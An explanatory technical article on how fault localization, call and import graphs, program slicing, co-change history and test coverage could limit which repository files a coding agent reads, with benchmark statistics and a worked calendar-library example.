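# How fault localization and dependency analysis can limit which files a coding agent reads

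## Which files a bug fix needs and which an agent can read

A coding agent is a program that gives a large language model tools for reading files, editing code and running commands. A user describes a change in ordinary language, and the agent tries to make it in an existing repository, which is a folder of software files and their past versions. Most of the files hold code, and others hold documentation, settings or data. When a user or developer finds a fault, they usually describe it in a short text called an issue. The developers respond with a patch, which lists the lines to remove from and add to certain files. To check that the patch works and breaks nothing else, they run the test suite, a collection of small programs that each call some part of the code and compare the result with the expected one.

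An agent works through an issue in a loop. The model reads the issue and picks an action, such as searching the repository for a word from the error message. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the output, and the model picks the next action. The agent typically searches, opens a few files, edits one, runs some tests, and goes back to reading if they fail. The record of these actions and outputs is the agent's trajectory. In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on 200 tasks; Claude Opus 4.8, the most successful, took about 25 steps per task, and Kimi K2.6 took about 62. In *Exploration Structure in LLM Agents for Multi-File Change Localization*, Fattha, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the usual pattern as one inspection per turn (open a directory, read a file, run a search), with the agent guessing where to start. If it uses up its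 allowed steps in the wrong part of the repository, it may never look at the right one.

Most files in a large repository have nothing to do with any given bug, but the request "fix this bug" doesn't name the relevant ones, and the agent can usually read all of them. *SWT-Bench* (2024) reports that the repositories behind SWE-bench, a widely used collection of test tasks for coding agents, average over 1,500 files and 300,000 lines of code. In the best-known subset of those tasks, *SWE-Proof* (2026) finds that the developers' own fix adds and removes 14 lines on average, with a median of seven. Can anyone tell in advance which files the agent will need, and does it still fix the bug if it reads only those?

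### Measuring what an agent reads

In an invented example, a repository of 400 files holds a calendar library, and an issue reports that times in Nepal, where clocks run five hours and 45 minutes ahead of UTC, are wrong by 15 minutes. The developers' fix changes three files: `parse.py`, which turns text into times; `zones.py`, which stores the offset of each time zone; and `docs/timezones.md`, which documents the formats that the library accepts. An agent given the same issue opens ten files, including `parse.py` and `zones.py` but not `docs/timezones.md`. It edits `parse.py` and `zones.py`, then stops.

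The agent's footprint is the set of repository files that it touches during the task. Its read footprint, the files it opens, has ten members here, and its edit footprint, the files it changes, has two. Judging a read footprint takes something to compare it with, a reference set of files that count as needed for the fix. The simplest choice is the list of files in the reference patch, the fix that the project's developers accepted. Two ratios then describe the run:

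- Precision is the share of the opened files that belong to the reference set: 2 of 10, or 0.2.
- Recall is the share of the reference set that the agent opened: 2 of 3, or 0.67.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) compute both ratios from trajectories this way in *Coherence Collapse*, for both files and functions. Researchers also report a full-coverage rate, the share of tasks for which the agent found every file in the reference set. The calendar run, with a recall of 0.67, counts as a miss. This rate is useful because a fix that needs three files can fail if the agent misses one, and average recall doesn't show how often that happens.

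An agent can have low precision even when it opens few files. The agent's precision was 0.2, but it left 390 of the 400 files closed. When a fix changes a single file, an agent that opens that file and three others has a precision of only 0.25.

### Why the changed files are a lower bound

A programmer can rarely change a function safely without knowing what other code passes to it and how that code uses the result. In the calendar library, someone editing `zones.py` would want to read the modules that get offsets from it, even though the patch doesn't change them. Some of the agent's eight extra files may therefore have been necessary reading. If an expert decided that three of them were, the reference set would grow to six files. The agent opened five of those, so the same run would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 0.83.

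Kim and colleagues measured how much this choice can change the results. They first counted only the files that the reference patch changes. Then they added the one-hop neighbourhood, meaning every function that directly calls a patched function or is directly called by one, along with the files that contain these functions. This expanded one patched file to about 12 files. They treat the patched files as a lower bound on what an agent needs to inspect and the neighbourhood as an upper bound. Across 16,758 trajectories, mean file recall fell from 0.76 against the patched files to 0.29 against the larger set. Agents rarely opened all the neighbours, even on tasks they went on to solve, which is decent evidence that most neighbours are optional. The neighbourhood isn't a strict upper bound, though, because a call graph leaves out files that neither make nor receive calls, such as a documentation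 page like `docs/timezones.md`.

Human judgement falls between the two bounds. For *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), experienced developers started from each task's reference patch, traced the code it depends on, and marked what they thought necessary. To check a selection, they gave GPT-5 only the marked code and looked for at least one patch that passed the tests. They marked 4,548 files over 1,136 tasks, an average of four per task, with averages of three for Python and six and a half for Go. The developers chose hard tasks with widely scattered changes, so four is probably high for an everyday bug. They also worked backwards from a finished fix, which an agent cannot do.

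The lower bound also has exceptions, because the developers' fix is seldom the only one possible. The January 2025 blog post *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* looked at 71 tasks whose reference patch changes more than one file. Ten leading systems of the time had together solved 29 of these tasks, and in 20 of the 29, at least one successful system had changed only one file. In one task from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, four systems passed the tests without changing either of the two files that the developers had changed. Passing the tests doesn't make these fixes good, and according to the post, many would probably need rework before a project accepted them. Still, on 350 tasks that two or more models solved, Kim and colleagues found that the models changed exactly the same functions 93.7% of the time. These are the easier tasks, though, because tasks that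 no model solved provide no successful fixes to compare.

Even the list of changed files depends on which edits are counted. Fattha and colleagues studied 19 benchmark tasks from Ansible, a tool for automating computer management. The benchmark's reference patches cover 63 files, while the developers' full contributions touched 171. Most of the other 108 were tests and changelog entries. If a localizer (a tool or model that predicts where a fix belongs) names a test file that the developers edited but the reference patch omits, its precision score falls.

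### The benchmarks and how many files their fixes change

A benchmark for coding agents is a set of tasks with a fixed method of scoring. Each task uses a real issue and the repository as it was just before developers merged the fix. The agent receives the old code and a description of the problem, but not the merged fix (the reference patch) or the tests used for grading. After the agent submits a patch, the benchmark runs tests that failed before the real fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. If all of them pass, the task counts as resolved, and the resolve rate is the share of tasks resolved. Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan (2026), in *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice*, point out that "resolved" doesn't establish that maintainers would accept the patch. For example, the calendar agent's two-file patch could well count as resolved,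 because tests of time arithmetic don't check documentation.

Three benchmarks supply most of the evidence on which files agents need. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 Python tasks that OpenAI selected in 2024 after experts reviewed 1,699 candidates. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that nearly half of the tasks come from the web framework Django and that an experienced engineer could finish around 90% of them in under an hour. Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder, drawing on 41 repositories and excluding trivial edits of up to ten lines (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-Bench Pro*). Amazon's SWE-PolyBench covers Java, JavaScript and TypeScript as well as Python (Rashid, Bock and colleagues, 2025, *SWE-PolyBench*). A smaller set, PolyBench Verified, later came into use.

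| Benchmark | Tasks | Average files changed by the reference patch | Count by |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 1.2 or 1.4 | Rashid and colleagues; Kim and colleagues |
| SWE-bench Pro | 1,865 | 4.1 | Deng and colleagues |
| SWE-PolyBench | 2,110 | 2.6 | Rashid and colleagues |
| PolyBench Verified | 382 | 1.6 | Kim and colleagues |

The two averages for SWE-bench Verified, 1.2 and 1.4 files per patch, can't both be right. *Do SWE-Agents Solve Multi-File Issues Like Humans?* reports that 429 of the 500 reference patches change exactly one file, so an average of 1.4 would require the other 71 to change almost four files each. Most of the multi-file patches listed in the post change two. Tan and colleagues also find an average of 1.2 in their sample of 200 tasks, so 1.2 is more likely, though the difference matters little.

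The share of tasks that involve several files matters more. It is 14% in SWE-bench Verified and 80% in SWE-bench Pro, as Fattha and colleagues note in explaining why they used Pro. A localizer that returns a single file can therefore look close to perfect on Verified and still miss part of most fixes in Pro. Pro's tasks involve more files partly because some of them request new features rather than bug fixes. *RealSWE* (2026) reports that, in a mix of tasks from both benchmarks, bug fixes average three files and 82 lines, and features average five files and 187 lines. Pro also makes the search easier by stating in its task descriptions any class or function names that the tests expect, which a real issue often wouldn't include.

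By 2026 SWE-bench Verified had lost much of its value as a test. That February, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on it. First, the answers had leaked. The tasks come from public repositories that model developers use as training data, and each of the three models OpenAI probed (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) could reproduce some reference patches or task details from memory. Second, some tests reject correct fixes. OpenAI's engineers audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the whole benchmark. In one, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions, so a working fix that uses another name fails.

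Of these two faults, the leak does more damage to research on which files an agent needs. Faulty tests distort the resolve rate but don't affect the list of changed files. When asked about a task from the astronomy library Astropy, Claude Opus 4.5 recalled the exact path of the file to change and the function inside it. A model that remembers the path doesn't need to search for the file, so it may read less on Verified than it would on a company's private code, and limiting its reading may do less harm on Verified than elsewhere.

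OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement, then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best models went from resolving 23.3% of Pro's 731 public tasks to 80.3% in eight months. After an audit, the company estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken, some because their tests are too strict and others because they leave out requirements that the tests enforce. Leaks looked rarer in Pro, however. In its February checks, OpenAI found no model that could recite a complete reference patch from it. Pro is still the better of the two benchmarks for testing whether an agent can find the right files. Experiments that run one model on the same tasks with and without some aid are also fairly reliable on either benchmark, since a broken test affects both sets of runs.

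### Why read less, and what it risks

The most obvious reason to limit what an agent reads is cost. Text that an agent reads normally stays in the model's context, and the model processes it again at each later step. Providers bill by the token, a fragment of a word. In the runs by Tan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 used about 367,000 tokens per task and GPT-5.5 about 1.3 million, including text that the model had already processed. The reference patches for these tasks average 13 lines. Reading accounts for only part of the token use, but *CONTEXTBENCH* reports that aggressive retrieval mainly adds tokens, and that all four models in its comparison tend to open too much rather than too little.

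Extra files can also mislead a model. Fattha and colleagues found that direct access to the file system could worsen a model's list of files to change, mainly because the model named too many test files.

Limiting which files an agent reads can also reduce security and privacy risks. A repository may contain passwords that someone forgot to remove, customer records in a folder of sample data, or code that the company keeps from most of its own staff. When the model runs on an outside provider's servers, the provider receives whatever the agent opens. A file may also contain text that an attacker planted to steer the agent. Fixing a time-zone bug requires none of this material, but the resolve rate and token count wouldn't measure the benefit of leaving it unread.

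But limiting which files an agent reads risks excluding one it needs. That can make the whole fix fail, whereas an unnecessary file only uses some tokens and perhaps some attention. Agents miss files even when they can read the entire repository. Kim and colleagues found that in GPT-5's failed runs with one popular agent program, the model had opened fewer than half of the changed files in 6.7% of cases on SWE-bench Verified and 18.8% on PolyBench Verified. If a limit excludes a needed file, the agent can't come across it later by chance.

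How much it matters that a needed file is missing from the list depends on the kind of limit. An advisory limit gives the agent a list of likely files, which it may ignore. A hard limit makes every file outside the list unreadable, and some coding tools already have settings that block chosen files. Suppose a localizer gives the calendar agent a list containing `parse.py` and `zones.py`. If the list is advisory, the agent can still search the documentation for "offset" and find `docs/timezones.md`. Under a hard limit it can't read that page, so the page stays wrong. Fattha and colleagues found documentation to be a blind spot for every method they tried, and nine of their 19 tasks required changing it.

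## Program analysis: what call graphs and imports can rule out

If a function in `parse.py` calls a function in `zones.py`, `parse.py` must first import `zones.py`. Both the call and the import appear in the source code, so a static analysis tool can collect them without running the program or using a language model. If a bug seems to be in `parse.py`, files with no connection to it seem safe to leave unread, as long as the analysis has found every connection. This saves much reading only if most files are unconnected.

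### Call graphs, import graphs and hops

An import graph has one node per file. To build it, a tool lists each file's import statements and works out which file in the repository, if any, each one refers to. The line `from zones import offset_for` in `parse.py` produces an edge from `parse.py` to `zones.py`. The line `import json` produces no edge, because that library's files are outside the repository.

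A call graph has one node per function, with an edge from each function to every function it calls. It takes more work to build, because the name in a call may be a variable that could hold any of several functions. *PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) describes a widely used builder for Python that works in two passes. The first pass records what each variable may hold, based on assignments, imports, return values and arguments, since passing a function as an argument assigns it to a parameter. PyCG repeats this pass until it finds nothing new. The second pass looks up which functions the name in each call may hold and adds an edge to each of them. In the paper's example, a method named `apply` takes a message and a function, and the program calls it once with `encrypt` and once with `decrypt`. PyCG links `apply` to both, even though its body mentions neither.

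Replacing each function with the file that contains it turns a call graph into a graph of files. Suppose the calendar library from the previous section contains these calls:

| File | Function | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| `cli.py` | `main` | `parse_time` |
| `parse.py` | `parse_time` | `offset_for` |
| `zones.py` | `offset_for` | `to_minutes` |
| `units.py` | `to_minutes` | nothing |
| `format.py` | `format_time` | `offset_for` |
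| `report.py` | `build_report` | `format_time` |

A breadth-first search finds every file within a chosen number of hops, *k*, of a starting file. It starts with `parse.py` at distance 0 and assigns distance 1 to every file that shares an edge with it. It then assigns distance 2 to any new neighbours of those files, and continues until it reaches distance *k* or runs out of new files. If the search follows edges in both directions, `zones.py` and `cli.py` are one hop from `parse.py`, `units.py` and `format.py` are two, and `report.py` is three. If it follows only outgoing calls, it finds `zones.py` and then `units.py`, and stops.

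With *k* set to 2, the two-way search returns five of the library's 400 files, including two of the three that the fix changes. The third, `docs/timezones.md`, contains no code and so has no edges, which means the search can't reach it at any value of *k*. Localizers such as LocAgent and CoSIL start from the same kind of code graph and have a language model follow its edges.

### Slices

A call graph treats a function as a unit, although often only some of its lines matter to a bug. Mark Weiser proposed a finer method in 1979, the program slice: all the statements that may affect the value of a chosen variable at a chosen point. Binkley and Gallagher, in *Program Slicing*, call that pair of statement and variable the slicing criterion. Here is a possible body for `parse_time`:

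```python
def parse_time(text):
    name = zone_part(text)       # 1
    clock = clock_part(text)     # 2
    offset = offset_for(name)    # 3
    print(name)                  # 4
    return clock - offset        # 5
```

Times in Nepal are wrong by 15 minutes, so a programmer might suspect `offset` on line 5. Line 3 sets `offset` from `name`, and line 1 sets `name` from `text`. The slice therefore leaves out lines 2 and 4 and includes lines 1 and 3, along with any statements in `zone_part` and `offset_for` that affect their return values.

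This is a static slice, which has to cover every possible input. If `offset_for` treats whole-hour zones in one branch and all others in a second, the static slice includes both. A dynamic slice covers one run, so for a run on a time in Nepal it includes only the second branch. Dynamic slices are usually much smaller, but someone has to run the program on an input that triggers the bug, and the result applies only to that input.

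### What a missing path proves

No tool can compute an exact static call graph for every program. *Total Recall?* (Helm, Keidel and colleagues, 2024) explains that an exact graph would have to capture all possible executions, which is an undecidable problem. For example, a function might run a long search and call `export` only when the search ends. The edge to `export` belongs in the graph only if the search ever ends, and no general procedure can determine that for every such search.

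A tool that builds call graphs will either include some calls that never happen or miss some that do. It over-approximates when it includes every call that might happen, for example by assuming that both branches of an `if` can run. A graph is sound if it contains every call that can occur in any run, even if it also contains calls that can't. If a sound graph has no path from the program's starting point to a function, that function never runs, so it can't have computed the wrong time.

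*NoCFG* (2021), which presents a lightweight call-graph builder, points out that a graph linking every function to every other one is sound, but such a graph rules out nothing. Practical builders leave out calls they can't resolve, to keep the graph small and the analysis fast, so a missing path in their graphs only suggests that one function can't reach another.

Even a sound graph proves only that code in files with no path to them can't run. A cut-off at two or three hops can exclude files that do have a path, so it is a guess about relevance. A fix may also involve files that don't run, such as documentation, or a file containing a function that nothing calls yet, when the bug is a missing call and the fix is to add it.

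### How large the connected set becomes

Even a tool that found every connection would be of little use if nearly everything in a program were connected, and the measurements suggest that much of it is.

In *An empirical study of static program slice size* (2007), Binkley, Gold and Harman computed every slice of 43 programs of up to 136,000 lines. With their most precise slicer, the average slice contained just under a third of the program. A simpler slicer that ignored calling context, meaning which caller a function returns to, produced slices 50% larger. Ruling out two thirds of a program helps, but a third of a 300,000-line repository is still 100,000 lines. Slicing probably rules out a smaller share of files than of lines, because a file stays in the set if even one of its lines is relevant.

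MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin measured connection between whole files. Their "propagation cost" is the share of all ordered pairs of files in which the first depends on the second, directly or through other files. In the table above, `cli.py` and `report.py` each depend on three other files, `parse.py` and `format.py` on two each, `zones.py` on one and `units.py` on none. If each file also counts as depending on itself, 17 of the 36 pairs are dependencies, a propagation cost of 47%. Real systems are sparser, to a degree that depends on how their developers organized them. Their paper *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* compares the Linux operating system with the Mozilla web browser. The first version of Mozilla was much less modular than Linux, but a deliberate redesign made it the more modular of the two. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?*, which applies the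 measure to Mozilla's successor, describes the ideal as many dependencies inside each module and few between modules. A dependency search from one file would rule out far more in a code base like that than in a less modular one of the same size.

The largest study of dependency distance comes from Google, where one system tests changes to most of the company's code. For each change, the system finds every test that depends on the changed files, directly or indirectly. In *Taming Google-Scale Continuous Testing*, Memon, Gao and colleagues (2017) saw up to 1.6 million such tests for a single change. They analyzed a month of data from 2016, covering more than 500,000 changes and 5.5 million tests, to find out how far broken tests tend to be from the change that broke them. They measured distance as the smallest number of dependency edges between the test and a changed file. Distances went up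 to 43, but tests more than ten edges away almost never broke.

They then simulated running only the nearby tests:

| Limit on distance | Share of affected tests run | Computing resources saved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 edges | 61% | 42% |
| 6 edges | 50% | 55% |

Memon and colleagues report that the simulation missed no breakage. This fits the rest of their data for the ten-edge limit but is harder to believe for the six-edge limit, because they also found that most breakages lay between five and ten edges away. A later Google study, *What Breaks Google*, again found that distance was a fairly good predictor of which changes break tests.

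The same result also means that when a test newly fails, the change responsible is almost always within ten edges of it. This gives an agent only a loose limit, because Google's edges connect packages in the build system, and a package can hold many files. Ten such edges span much more code than ten function calls. Even with the ten-edge limit, 61% of the affected tests remained. Google's code base is also unusually deep, and the researchers don't expect the number ten to carry over to other companies.

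### What the graphs leave out

All of this assumes that the tools find the connections that exist. To check, researchers compare a static call graph with a reference and compute its recall, the share of real calls that appear in the graph.

Salis and colleagues made reference call graphs by hand for five Python packages of under 3,500 lines each, spending about ten hours on each package. PyCG found 69.9% of the calls in these graphs, and 99.2% of the calls it reported were correct. Two older tools, Pyan and Depends, found 21% and 14% of the calls. On 112 tiny test programs, each built around one language feature, PyCG missed no calls in 103. Helm and colleagues use this gap (92% of the small tests against 70% of real calls) to argue that small tests are weak evidence of how a tool performs on real programs. *CPyGraph* (2026), a newer builder, scores the same 103 of 112.

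Recording calls while programs run provides a reference for checking call graphs without having to build one by hand. In *DyPyBench*, Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel (2024) ran the test suites of 50 Python projects and recorded which functions called which. PyCG crashed or ran out of time or memory on 11 of the projects. In the other 39, its graphs contained only 49% of the recorded calls. The omissions matter less for an agent choosing files, because 59% of the called functions that PyCG missed were methods of built-in types, such as the one that strips spaces from a string, and no repository file defines those. About another 12% were naming mismatches. The remaining missed functions, about 15% of all the functions recorded as called, are real gaps.

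| Builder | Reference | Recall | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyCG (Python) | Hand-made graphs of 5 packages | 70% | Salis and colleagues |
| PyCG (Python) | Recorded calls in 39 projects | 49% | Bouzenia and colleagues |
| NoCFG (Python) | Recorded calls in 5 projects | 89% | *NoCFG* |

JARVIS, a successor to PyCG, does somewhat better. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python*, report a recall of 82% when they count all functions equally, and 66% when they count along chains of calls from the program's starting point. The second figure matters more for a search over several hops, since one missing call breaks the chain. If a graph had 70% of all calls and the gaps fell at random, a chain of three calls would be complete only about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). When the analysis also included the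 code of outside libraries, precision fell to 35% for JARVIS and 19% for PyCG, so most of the edges were false.

Java tools miss less, partly because Java programs declare the types of their variables. *On the Recall of Static Call Graph Construction in Practice* (2020) reports a median recall of 88% on real programs. The best available support for dynamic features raises that to 94% but makes the analysis much slower. *Agentic Root Cause Reasoning and Localization of Unsoundness in Static Call Graph* (Rafieian, Hicks and Wei, 2026) compares three established Java call graph builders on the same 25 programs. WALA missed 223 calls between application functions, OPAL missed 448 and Soot missed 548.

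### Why calls go missing, and what one gap can hide

Missing calls have a few common causes:

- **Dynamic dispatch.** The call `zone.offset()` runs a different method depending on which class `zone` belongs to. A tool that can't work out the class must link the call to every method named `offset` or to none.
- **Reflection.** A program can build the name of a class as text and then load the class by that name. Rafieian and colleagues give a short Java example in which the name sits in a variable. OPAL looks only for names written out directly in the call, so it drops the edge and gives no warning.
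- **Plugins and frameworks.** Outside code may call into the repository. In one Python package, a class for logging users in has methods that nothing in the package calls, because a framework runs them when a program first reads certain settings.
- **Configuration.** The connection may be written in a file that isn't code. The remote-execution tool Fabric names its starting function in its package metadata. A search that starts from the functions named `main` reaches one of its 81 functions, even in the hand-made graph.
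- **Implicit calls.** Python runs methods when a program reads certain attributes or enters a `with` block, although neither looks like a call.

The Python examples come from *When Static Reachability Says No* (Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, 2026), which tested the assumption an exclusion relies on, that functions a call graph shows as unreachable won't run. The researchers used the analysis tool Joern to build call graphs of two small command-line programs, listed every function shown as unreachable from the start of the program, and then ran the programs. In asciinema, which records terminal sessions, 113 of the 123 "unreachable" functions ran. In Sublist3r, which looks up internet subdomains, 19 of 24 did.

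They picked these programs because Joern's graph and the hand-made graph disagreed about them, so the error rates are higher than a random sample would give. The causes of the errors are more generally useful. In asciinema, four missing edges cut off 50 of the 113 functions. Three of the four came from a common way to handle subcommands. The main file stores classes such as `RecordCommand` in a table, and later creates an instance of whichever class the user's command selects. Joern didn't connect the creation of that instance to the classes, so everything beneath the recording and playback commands looked unreachable. Recall doesn't reflect this damage, because a missing call to one small function counts the same as a missing call that leads to half the program. Some gaps were also quite arbitrary. Joern linked the creation of an object when the class name began with a capital letter, but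 missed nine of eleven cases where it began with a lower-case one.

An import graph would have worked better here. The main file has to import `RecordCommand` to put it in a table, so the import edge exists even though the call edge is missing. Import graphs are coarser, since a file may import a module for one constant, but this helps when choosing files because they rarely miss a connection when a function is called through a variable. They do miss plugins and any other code that a program loads by a name it computes or reads from a settings file.

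A builder could also report where its graph is likely to have gaps. Rafieian and colleagues had an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 trace missing calls to their causes inside the three Java tools and insert warnings there. On programs that the agent hadn't examined, the warnings flagged between 74% and 92% of the missing calls. A reading limit could use such warnings to let the coding agent read more files wherever the graph is likely to be incomplete. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski tried something similar for Python, with less success. Their rule, based on each function's name and immediate surroundings, caught 62 of asciinema's 113 wrong verdicts. Most of the rest were for functions several calls below the gap, where nothing nearby looked unusual.

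### Files that change together

Version history can reveal connections that analyzing the code would not. If developers have often changed `parse.py` and `docs/timezones.md` in the same commit (a saved set of changes), the two files are probably related, even though neither refers to the other. Gall, Hajek and Jazayeri described this pattern in 1998, using the release history of a telecommunications system, and called it logical coupling. Many researchers now call it co-change.

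Zimmermann and colleagues turned the idea into a recommendation tool in 2004. For each pair of files, such a tool counts the commits that change both, which is the pair's support. Dividing the support by the number of commits that change the first file gives the confidence. Suppose developers changed `parse.py` in 20 commits and a documentation page in 10, and 8 of these commits changed both, so the support is 8. The confidence that a change to `parse.py` also needs a change to the page is 8/20, or 0.4. In the other direction it is 8/10, or 0.8. Adding an edge for every pair above some threshold puts the page one hop from `parse.py`. This would help with documentation, one of the worst gaps in dependency analysis.

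Co-change also misses relevant files. In the 2004 tests, the tool predicted only about a quarter of the other files that developers changed. New files have no history. A commit that reformats 200 files links all of them to each other, so tools usually skip very large commits. A changelog changes along with almost everything, so it gets high confidence but doesn't help locate the bug. History also records only edits, so if developers always read `units.py` before changing `zones.py` but never need to change `units.py` itself, no commit shows the connection. Co-change is therefore better at predicting which files an agent will edit than which it will read, and it works best as a supplement to import and call edges.

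### How many hops are worth searching

A search narrows less with each hop it follows. Kim and colleagues found that one hop turns one patched file into about 12. If every file had that many neighbours, two hops could reach more than 100 files and three hops more than 1,000, though real growth is slower because neighbourhoods overlap. Most repositories also have a few files that almost everything uses, and these link otherwise distant code. If `parse.py` and 150 other files all write messages through a shared `log.py`, a two-way search puts all 150 within two hops of `parse.py`, whatever they do. A second hop adds fewer files if the search ignores such hubs or follows calls in only one direction.

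One hop is therefore a sensible default for a list of likely files, with a second hop where the code is modular. By the third hop, a two-way search probably excludes little. Distance can still help to decide which files to read first, as it did at Google. These estimates assume that the search begins at the right file. If it doesn't, a tight limit can exclude the file that contains the bug.

The number of hops from the starting file is a weak basis for a hard limit on what the agent reads. The safest files to exclude are those with no path to the starting file in either direction, at any distance, in a graph that combines imports, calls and co-change. These are typically separate programs that share the repository, or old tools that nothing imports any more. Before excluding them, someone should still check for plugins and settings files that load code by name. Documentation, configuration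 and data files need a separate rule, because a dependency graph omits them even when the fix needs them.

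## Test evidence: what failing tests can rule out

A coverage tool records every line or function that runs during a test on one input, whereas a dependency graph shows only which code could run. If a test fails without ever running `format.py`, nothing in `format.py` can have caused the failure by running. This holds even where plugins, reflection or other features leave gaps in a call graph, because the tool records calls as they happen instead of predicting them from the source code. A dynamic slice narrows the record further, to the statements that affected the wrong value.

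### Code that matters without running

A failing test may not run every file that needs changes, for several reasons. One is missing code. *Evaluating and improving fault localization* (Pearson, Campos and colleagues, 2017) reports that 30% of the fixes in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs from Java programs, only add code, and a coverage tool can't record unwritten lines. This often doesn't matter for choosing files, since the new line may belong in a function that the failing test already runs. It matters when the missing code is a call into another file that also needs changes.

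Configuration and data files can cause a failure without executing. If `zones.py` read its offsets from a table in `offsets.csv`, a wrong number in the table would make the Nepal tests fail, but the coverage record would list only `zones.py`. A log of the files the program opens during the test would also include `offsets.csv`. Declarations, such as the data type of a variable, don't execute either, and 3% of the bugs in Defects4J involve only declarations.

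Python runs the lines outside any function only once, when a program first imports the file. `zones.py` might build its table of offsets in those lines. If an earlier test has already imported `zones.py`, a record of the failing test alone can leave them out, even though they produced the wrong offset. Running the failing test in a fresh process avoids the problem, but then every imported file counts as having run, including files whose functions the test never calls.

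A test can also stop too early. Most tests end at their first failed check, so the record omits any code that the later checks would have run. *Studying the Impact of Early Test Termination Due to Assertion Failure* (2025) gives the example of a test with two checks, each for a different branch of the program. If the first check fails and no other test covers the second branch, a fault in that branch raises no suspicion. Splitting the test in two solves this.

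### Scoring files by the tests that run them

The failing tests usually run far more code than the faulty part. Spectrum-based fault localization uses the passing tests to rank what remains: code is more suspicious if many failing tests and few passing tests run it. Its two best-known formulas are Tarantula and Ochiai. For a piece of code *s*, which can be a line, a function or a file:

```
Tarantula(s) = (f / F) / (f / F + p / P)
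Ochiai(s)    = f / √(F × (f + p))
```

Here *f* is the number of failing tests that run *s*, and *p* is the number of passing tests that run it. *F* and *P* are the total numbers of failing and passing tests. Both scores go from 0 to 1.

Suppose two of the calendar library's 100 tests fail, and both involve times in Nepal. Most tests that use `parse.py` parse dates without a time zone, so they never run `zones.py`.

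| File | Failing tests that run it (of 2) | Passing tests that run it (of 98) | Ochiai | Tarantula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `zones.py` | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| `units.py` | 2 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| `parse.py` | 2 | 48 | 0.20 | 0.67 |
| `format.py` | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

For `zones.py`, the Ochiai score is 2 / √(2 × 8) = 0.50, and the Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 6/98) = 0.94. For `parse.py`, the Ochiai score is 2 / √(2 × 50) = 0.20, and the Tarantula score is 1 / (1 + 48/98) = 0.67.

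The fix has to change both `zones.py` and `parse.py`. The ranking puts them far apart but is still useful, because an agent that follows it starts with one of them and reads only one unnecessary file, `units.py`, before reaching the other. Limiting the agent to files with an Ochiai score above 0.25 would be worse, since it would exclude `parse.py`, which scores low because many passing tests run its correct parts. The scores are more useful for deciding what to read first than what to exclude, except for a score of 0, which means that no failing test ran the file. The documentation page `docs/timezones.md` has no score.

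The two formulas can disagree. If one of the two failing tests runs a file and no passing test does, Tarantula gives the file the maximum score of 1, even though the other failing test never ran it. Ochiai gives it 0.71. Both formulas depend on having enough varied tests. *Improving Compiler Bug Isolation by Leveraging Large Language Models* (2025), which deals with Ochiai rankings of whole source files, describes a GCC compiler bug for which an advanced test generator produced only three passing programs. The paper also reports that a finer-grained record of execution improved the ranking for 47 of 120 compiler bugs and worsened it for 34.

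### How well the rankings work on real bugs

Researchers long tested these formulas on artificial faults, which are easy to make in large numbers. For example, a tool changes a plus sign to a minus sign, and the formula should rank that line near the top. Pearson and colleagues checked whether the results carried over to real bugs. They ran seven techniques on 310 real bugs from Defects4J and on 2,995 artificial ones, made by altering the same statements that the real fixes had changed. Five of the techniques were spectrum-based, including Tarantula and Ochiai. The other two were mutation-based, meaning they make small changes to each statement and check whether the test results change.

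Earlier papers had made ten claims that one of these techniques beats another. Seven were confirmed on the artificial faults, though mostly with negligible differences, and none on the real ones. The mutation-based technique Metallaxis ranked first of seven techniques on artificial faults and sixth on real faults. The choice of formula made little difference among the spectrum-based techniques. On real faults, the first faulty statement was on average 4.1% of the way down Ochiai's list and 4.3% of the way down Tarantula's.

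Four percent of a large program is still a lot of code. Pearson and colleagues therefore also counted how often the faulty statements appeared near the top of the list, this time for 395 real bugs. These are the results for DStar, the best spectrum-based technique:

| Statements read from the top of the list | Bugs with at least one faulty statement found | Bugs with all faulty statements found |
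|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 17% |
| 10 | 39% | 23% |
| 200 | 82% | 57% |

The last column matters most for a reading limit, since 76% of the fixes span several statements. A limit of 200 statements would have hidden part of the faulty code in 43% of the bugs. A limit on files should hide less of the faulty code, because an agent that opens a file for one suspicious line also sees the lines around it, but this experiment didn't measure that.

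Even these figures are somewhat optimistic, because developers committed the failing tests in Defects4J along with the fix, when they already knew where the bug was. *Comparing User-Provided Tests to Developer-Provided Tests* (Just, Parnin and colleagues, 2018) replaced these tests with ones that users had included in their bug reports, and localization became 5–14% worse. The users' tests had weaker checks and ran more code unrelated to the bug.

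A good ranking doesn't guarantee faster debugging. In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (2011), Parnin and Orso gave 34 graduate students 30 minutes each to fix two bugs, one in a Tetris game of about 2,400 lines and one in NanoXML, a 4,400-line library for reading XML files. In the main experiment, 24 students used a list of statements ranked by Tarantula for one bug and ordinary debugging tools for the other. The Tetris task took an average of 12:42 minutes with the list and 14:14 without it, and the NanoXML task took 20:16 with it and 22:30 without. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both tasks, however, those with the list averaged 8:51 minutes on Tetris, compared with 14:28 for those without it.

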